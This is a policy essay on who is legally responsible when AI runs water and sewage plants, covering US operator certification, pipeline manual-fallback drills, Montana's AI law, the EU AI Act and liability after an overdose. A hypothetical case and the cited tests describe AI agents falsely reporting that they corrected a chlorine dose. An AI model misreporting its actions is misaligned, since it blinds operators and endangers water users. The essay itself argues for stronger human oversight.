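Hosting the model at the plant keeps it running if the internet fails or the supplier closes, and keeps the plant's data on site. But the models that a utility can host may be weaker. A written description of the plant helps a small model, but it helps a large one about as much, so the gap remains. In Joo and Kim's tasks, the description raised the smallest model's average score from about 0.50 to 0.74 and the largest's from 0.67 to 0.89. In their live runs, GLM-5.2, the only downloadable model they tried, made far more unsupported claims than the closed model.

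Local hosting also gives the utility a server to maintain. A village that has never changed its controller's factory password is unlikely to keep an AI server up to date. A crew shared by several utilities could update it remotely, but that would require a link into the plant, which an attacker could also use.

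## Who the law holds responsible for running a plant

Interlocks, dose limits and hand controls cost money, and many utilities will pay for them only if the law requires it. Few laws mention AI in waterworks. Older rules about operators matter more because most require a person in charge, and some would make full AI control illegal.

### Certified operators in the United States

In 1996 Congress told the EPA to set minimum standards for the state schemes that license drinking-water operators. The EPA's *Final guidelines for the Certification and Recertification of the Operators* (1999) set those standards, which are still the national baseline. Each state must require the owner of a water system to put a certified operator in "responsible charge", which means making the daily operating decisions that directly affect the water's quality or quantity. Other operating staff also need certificates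 if their decisions about the process affect public health.

A certificate requires passing an exam, having a high school diploma or an accepted substitute, and working at a plant for a minimum period. A model can't meet these requirements. The system would still need an operator in responsible charge even if, as an owner might argue, the rule on "operating personnel" doesn't cover a model because a model isn't personnel. Under full AI control, the operator named on the form would make no decisions, so nobody would meet the definition of that role. The guidelines therefore seem to rule out full AI control, although the EPA wrote them with human operators in mind and a court could read them differently.

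The EPA's guidelines allow a plant to run with very little human control. A certified operator must be "available" for each operating shift, but only has to be reachable in time to act. The EPA accepts a "circuit rider", one operator who serves several small systems, which is the shared-crew arrangement that earlier sections recommended for villages. The guidelines also define an operating shift as the time when operator decisions that affect public health are necessary. An owner whose AI made every decision could therefore claim that its plant had no operating shifts and that nobody had to be reachable at night.

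The guidelines also don't mention running a plant by hand. States choose what the exam covers and what training operators need to renew their certificates, which they must do at least every three years. If a state's courses left out manual operation, an operator who had only ever approved doses chosen by an AI could keep renewing until retirement.

Automating a plant can raise the qualification its operator needs. Green River College's *Water Treatment Purification Plant Criteria Worksheet*, which rates plants in Washington State, gives no points for instruments that only monitor and sound alarms, one point for limited control such as remote shutdown, and more for fuller automation. The operator in charge must hold a certificate at least as high as the plant's class, so a heavily automated plant may need a more highly certified operator. This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation calls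 for more skilled operators, but it would be a problem for a village that bought AI because it couldn't find an operator.

People who program a plant's SCADA system need no certificate unless they also make decisions about the process. A contractor who repairs a screen clearly makes no such decisions. But an AI supplier's engineer may decide how heavily the model should weigh the cost of chlorine against the risk of a low chlorine residual, which looks like a process decision for every plant that uses the model. A state could probably require certificates for such engineers just by interpreting its existing rule.

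The EPA's only sanction against a state that ignores the guidelines is to withhold 20% of its yearly federal grant for water-system loans. A state also can't weaken the standards it had in early 1998 unless it justifies the change and the EPA agrees. A state that wanted to let AI run plants with no operator in charge would therefore have to persuade the EPA or lose that part of its grant.

None of this covers sewage, where certification depends on state law. Pennsylvania's rule sets duties for the owners and operators of sewage works that treat more than 2,000 gallons (about 7.6 cubic metres) a day, according to the state's Department of Environmental Protection. The American Water Works Association supports mandatory certification of whoever is in charge of a water or sewage plant (*Policy Statement for comment*).

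### What unattended plants must have

The Great Lakes conditions for unattended river-water plants, described in the first section, would also prevent full AI control, since they require a certified operator to be on standby at all times and to visit every day. But the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012) puts them in a policy statement, not among the standards themselves. The board's policy statements recommend an approach and may never become standards, and each state adjusts the document to its own law. New York's health code lists the 2012 edition in an appendix, with details of where to read it (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Recommended Standards for Water Works, 2012 Edition*).

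The conditions leave room for AI to choose the doses, but some would be hard to meet with a learned model. The owner needs an operations manual that takes staff step by step through using the control system "under all water quality conditions", so someone would have to explain how the model behaves in floodwater muddier than any in its training records. Staff must also check the communication and control system every week and should run challenge tests, in which they simulate a fault to see whether the alarm responds.

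The condition on manual operation is weaker than it appears. It requires the plant's *control system* to let staff operate all the equipment manually, and buttons on a SCADA screen might satisfy that. Those buttons would be no use to a crew that had lost the control system itself, as some did in July 2026. The condition also covers only the equipment, and the policy does not require any test of whether the standby operator could run the plant.

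The Wisconsin Administrative Code sets similar conditions, including manual override of every treatment operation, a daily visit by an operator and named standby operators for the hours when nobody is on site. The owner of a plant under full AI control would have no standby operators to name. The code also lists an alarm for when a chemical feed goes above or below its desired range. At Glassford, an alarm on the pump's output would have gone off despite the false chlorine reading, but someone would still have had to take it seriously.

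### The pipeline rule

Federal law already requires pipeline companies to test their plans for operating without computers. Under eCFR's *Control room management*, the rule for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids, a company that runs a pipeline from a control room must "test and verify an internal communication plan to provide adequate means for manual operation" every calendar year, with no more than 15 months between tests. Gas pipelines have a matching rule.

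*Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), from the US pipeline regulator PHMSA, describes the drill a company holds to test its communication plan. The drill assumes the whole SCADA system has failed, and staff may not use any equipment that would probably be down in a real failure. They have to get enough qualified people to the valves and pumps in time, read gauges by hand, pass the readings on and practise the critical decisions. The drill need only cover a representative sample of the equipment. The company has to fix any problem promptly and check at the next drill that the fix worked.

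A water regulator could copy most of this, but not the exemption as it stands. A pipeline company that would simply stop pumping after a SCADA failure needs only a procedure for shutting down safely and watching the pipe, because oil can stay in a pipeline. A waterworks could stop only for as long as its tanks lasted, and a sewage works could hardly stop at all. A water version of the rule could tie the exemption to storage. A town with two days of water might then plan for a one-day shutdown, while a sewage works with a six-hour holding tank would have to show that its staff could keep it running.

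The pipeline rule also applies only where a company has "a controller working in a control room". Under PHMSA's guidance, controllers remain subject to the rule even if the software can put the pipeline into a safe condition by itself. A company with no human controllers might argue that the rule no longer applied to it. If that argument succeeded, the arrangement that most needs the test would be exempt. A water rule should put the duty on the plant's owner, whether people or software run the plant.

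Other parts of the rule would have helped at Glassford. After a change to equipment that affects safety, staff must compare the reading on the screen with the reading on the instrument in the field. Scottish Water had changed the dosing mode the day before the alarms, and that comparison would probably have exposed the scaling error. Companies must also list the safety alarms that staff have suppressed every month, but the list would have to be daily to help with a tank that is overdosing hour after hour.

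The cost looks bearable. The record-keeping section of PHMSA's *Control Room Management / Human Factors* estimates that compliance takes pipeline companies about 127,328 hours a year, or roughly 61 full-time jobs across the industry. A yearly drill in which two people ran each of the 49,738 US community water systems by hand for eight hours would take about 796,000 hours. At the median operator's wage, that is $23 million a year, or 7 cents per US resident. A village of 1,000 would pay $464. Plants without hand controls would have to install them first, which would cost far more than the drill.

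### Montana's 2025 law

In 2025 Montana considered a duty of this kind for AI and dropped it. Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, covered critical infrastructure that an AI system controls "in whole or in part". It would have required owners to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a plan for continuing to run the facility without the AI, review that plan every year, and consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause.

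Legislators then removed all three clauses. The enacted version, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the owner write a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system. In writing it, the owner must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. Federal law already requires larger US water systems to write emergency plans, so some owners might claim that an emergency plan with no mention of AI satisfies the Montana law.

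It is also unclear which AI systems the law covers. It applies to waterworks, sewage works and pump stations, which are on the state's list of critical infrastructure facilities (Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025)). But it covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", and the act doesn't define that phrase. Colorado's AI law uses it for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the law would not cover an AI's decision about how much chlorine to add to water. The act sets no penalty for owners who don't write a policy.

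The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), whose section on infrastructure would permit full AI control, might also make a stricter rule harder to pass. Under the act, a government restriction on computing that infringes citizens' rights to property or free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The original bill listed ensuring that AI-run infrastructure can return to human control as an example of such an interest. The final act instead lists ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. A private water company could therefore argue that a town ordinance requiring manual fallback went further than the act allows. The argument might fail, since the list of examples isn't complete and safe water is about as compelling an interest as a government can have, but the company could still keep a small town in court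 for a year or two.

*Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, describes the change as a softening of the rules. Montana's certified operators keep their role for now because the EPA's guidelines apply there as everywhere else, and the AI law adds almost nothing to those guidelines.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

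These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)) and is now in force (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). A European utility that hands its dosing to AI this winter therefore has about a year in which the high-risk rules don't apply. Suppliers also have a reason to sell before the duties start, because under the act's transitional article a system already in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have a final deadline for complying.

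Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The utility has to give the job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The overseers can work elsewhere, so a plant with nobody on site could comply, as long as someone was expected to take over if necessary.

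A person can satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act without knowing how to run a plant. The overseer presses stop, the AI hands over to fixed rules in the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), and the system is then in a safe state under the act. If the PLCs have also failed, the act has no remedy, because it regulates the AI system and not the water service. The American agencies' voluntary guidance of December 2025 similarly accepts conventional automation as a fallback.

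It is less clear whether ordinary process control counts as high-risk. The act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health or safety or property. An AI that sets the chlorine dose meets this definition because a wrong dose can make people ill. An AI that schedules pumps to save electricity usually wouldn't, if it couldn't empty the tanks. Lewis Silkin notes that not all AI in the listed sectors is high-risk.

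One of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, describes safety components more narrowly. It says that in critical infrastructure they are systems that protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function", and gives monitoring of water pressure as an example. On that reading, a pressure monitor would be high-risk but an AI that ran the entire plant would not, because the plant couldn't function without it. A utility would therefore have a better argument for escaping the rules if it handed over more control. Recitals can't override the articles, so the wider definition should prevail, though a supplier would probably still argue for the narrower one.

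Sewage seems to be outside the act's high-risk list, because Annex III names the *supply* of water but not waste water. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities, which treats drinking water and waste water as separate sectors, so "supply of water" probably doesn't cover sewage. If so, the sewer-pump agents in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, which were tested only in simulation, could be used in a real European city without meeting Article 14. The gap is odd, because sewage allows the least time to intervene of any service in this comparison.

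### An international guideline

K-water has led work on ISO 25288, an international standard that Segye Ilbo describes as a guideline for AI-based water supply management. Experts from 41 member countries unanimously approved the committee draft in January 2026. The next draft had passed its official vote by October, and K-water expects the final standard in 2027.

A guideline of this kind makes recommendations, and inspectors normally can't certify that anyone complies with it. It becomes binding only if a government writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract. It therefore neither permits nor forbids full AI control, and a country that adopted it would still have to decide who must be on call. Judging by its subject, it doesn't cover sewage.

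The guideline could still have influence, because after an accident a court might treat a published international guideline as evidence of what a careful utility does. K-water also sells the technology that the guideline describes. There is nothing improper in that, since the company has more experience of AI dosing than anyone else, but a recommendation that suited K-water's way of working would give it an advantage in every tender that cited the recommendation.

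### When the AI overdoses a town

Suppose a sensor fails one night and a town's AI holds the chlorine at 15 mg/L for six hours. Forty people become ill with burning throats and vomiting. The standby operator gets an alarm at 2 a.m., reads the AI's false report that it has corrected the dose, and goes back to sleep. Some of the agents' reports in Joo and Kim's tests were also false.

The town may not even have broken the federal limit on chlorine, which is 4 mg/L averaged over a year of samples. If every sample in one month measured 15 mg/L and those in the other eleven months measured the usual 0.7, the average would be 1.9. The state might have stricter rules, and the utility would have to explain itself to its customers, but the regulator's case would be weaker than the forty patients would expect.

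Regulators would still pursue the utility first. The Safe Drinking Water Act puts its duties on whoever owns or operates the water system, and a contract with an AI company doesn't remove them. In a civil case, the patients would usually have to show that the utility was careless. They could point to a dosing pump with no cap, or to the lack of a second chlorine sensor. Many states limit what people can recover from a public body, so customers of a city department might receive less than customers of a private company for the same injury.

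The EPA's guidelines require states to be able to revoke an operator's certificate, and to suspend it for misconduct such as gross negligence or a failure to use reasonable care. Going back to sleep looks careless if the operator could have opened a second screen and seen 15 mg/L, but not if the AI's message was the only information available. Penalties can go beyond losing a certificate, as in the Walkerton case, where a court sentenced Stan Koebel to a year in jail and his brother to nine months of house arrest, though the inquiry had also blamed the province.

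If an AI had full control of a plant, the town would still have to name an operator in responsible charge to satisfy the EPA's guidelines. That person could lose their licence over doses they had no power to change, and the threat wouldn't make the AI any more careful. PHMSA has a better principle for pipelines, under which anyone who overrules a controller is then in control of the pipeline, is responsible for what follows and must be qualified. Applied to water, this principle would move responsibility from the named operator to whoever decided that the AI's dose should stand, who might be a manager or the supplier.

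The supplier may be the hardest to hold liable. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about the fees the customer has paid. If the town paid $50,000 a year and the claims came to $2 million, a cap of one year's fees would leave the town to pay 97.5% of them. The patients didn't sign the contract, so they could sue the supplier directly, but they might have to prove it was careless. The maker of a defective product can be liable even without carelessness, although American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

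The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective model won't have to prove that the developer was careless, and a court may presume a defect if the developer withholds relevant evidence. The directive compensates people, not utilities, so a town would have to recover its own losses under its contract.

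Much of this would depend on records. If the AI's log is on the supplier's servers, the supplier holds the best evidence of its own mistake, which is another drawback of depending on the supplier. It would probably be fair to hold each party responsible for the part of the harm it could most easily have prevented. The utility could have capped the pump and calibrated the sensor, but only the supplier could have stopped the model from reporting a correction it hadn't made.

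### Proposals and what they would cost

Licensing the AI is an obvious idea, since the law already licenses the people whose work it would do. Simulated storms and failed sensors could replace the exam, and a trial like the six-month one in the Great Lakes policy, with a certified operator on duty, could replace work experience. Staffing one post around the clock for six months takes about 4,370 hours and costs about $127,000. A city with operators already on shift would pay little extra, but a village of 1,000 would pay $127 per resident. If 20 such villages had identical treatment units and similar wells, they could share one trial for about $6 per resident.

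Renewing a model's licence would be awkward because a supplier might update the model every month, whereas a person's skills change slowly. If every update needed a new trial, suppliers would leave known faults in place for half a year, but without any new trials the licence would soon describe a model that no longer existed. A regulator could require a short set of simulated tests for each update and a full trial only when the model gained new powers.

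Revocation would be worse, because suspending a model would leave every plant that uses it without an operator on the same day, while suspending a human operator leaves only one plant looking for a replacement. The same problem affects the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026 and that hasn't passed. According to Hammer, a newsletter writer, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of an AI system after a catastrophe, such as one with ten or more deaths. The bill covers only systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, so it would miss the small decision-tree models at K-water's plants. It might cover a large language model that ran waterworks, but a shutdown order would be safe only if those plants could run without the model.

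A duty to keep a manual fallback would deal with that. The legislator who drafted Montana's original bill had most of the wording right, and the pipeline rule supplies the yearly test. The duty also needs a specific time limit, because "reasonable time" means something different for a deep well than for a sewage works. The law could require owners to show that staff can restore service by hand before the stored water or spare tank space runs out. This would cost most villages a few hundred dollars a year in wages. It would cost much more for owners who want to build plants with no hand controls, and they would be the ones to lobby against the rule.

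Incident reports would cost the least, at $232 a year for a utility that files two, each taking four hours. Under the AI Act as adopted, suppliers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's 2025 AI law also has a 15-day deadline, Hammer notes, but it covers the largest AI developers, not utilities. A water rule would need to cover smaller events, such as an interlock that stopped a wrong dose or an operator who overrode the AI. But most violations at American community systems are already failures to monitor or report, and another form for operators would probably lead to more of them. The control system could instead send a report automatically whenever an interlock trips, which would also stop a worried manager from leaving the event out.

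| Proposal | Village of 1,000 | City of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month trial before licensing an AI | $127,000, or $6,300 if 20 villages share it | Little extra, with operators already on shift |
| One day a year of running by hand | $464 for two people | $3,480 for a crew of 15 |
| Two incident reports a year | $232 | $232 |

These figures cover wages at the median rate. They exclude benefits, simulators, hand controls and the regulator's staff. A state would need inspectors who could judge a trial of a learned model, and it would compete for them with the companies that build the models.

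Of the proposals, requiring public consent has the least support in law. The closest existing requirement is in the EPA's guidelines, under which a state must involve operators, customers and other interested groups in running and revising its certification scheme. Inviting public comments on a new rule isn't enough. A state that revised its scheme to allow for AI would therefore have to involve these groups, but a town has no such duty when it lays off its last operator.

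A council could put that decision to a vote at an ordinary election for very little money, but voters can judge a water bill more easily than the chance of a failure once in 50 years. Some of the people who will live with the decision in 20 years also can't vote yet. The council could ask for consent again every few years, while the town still has someone who can teach the work. Sewage needs a wider vote, because the people who would find an overflow in their river live downstream, usually in another town.
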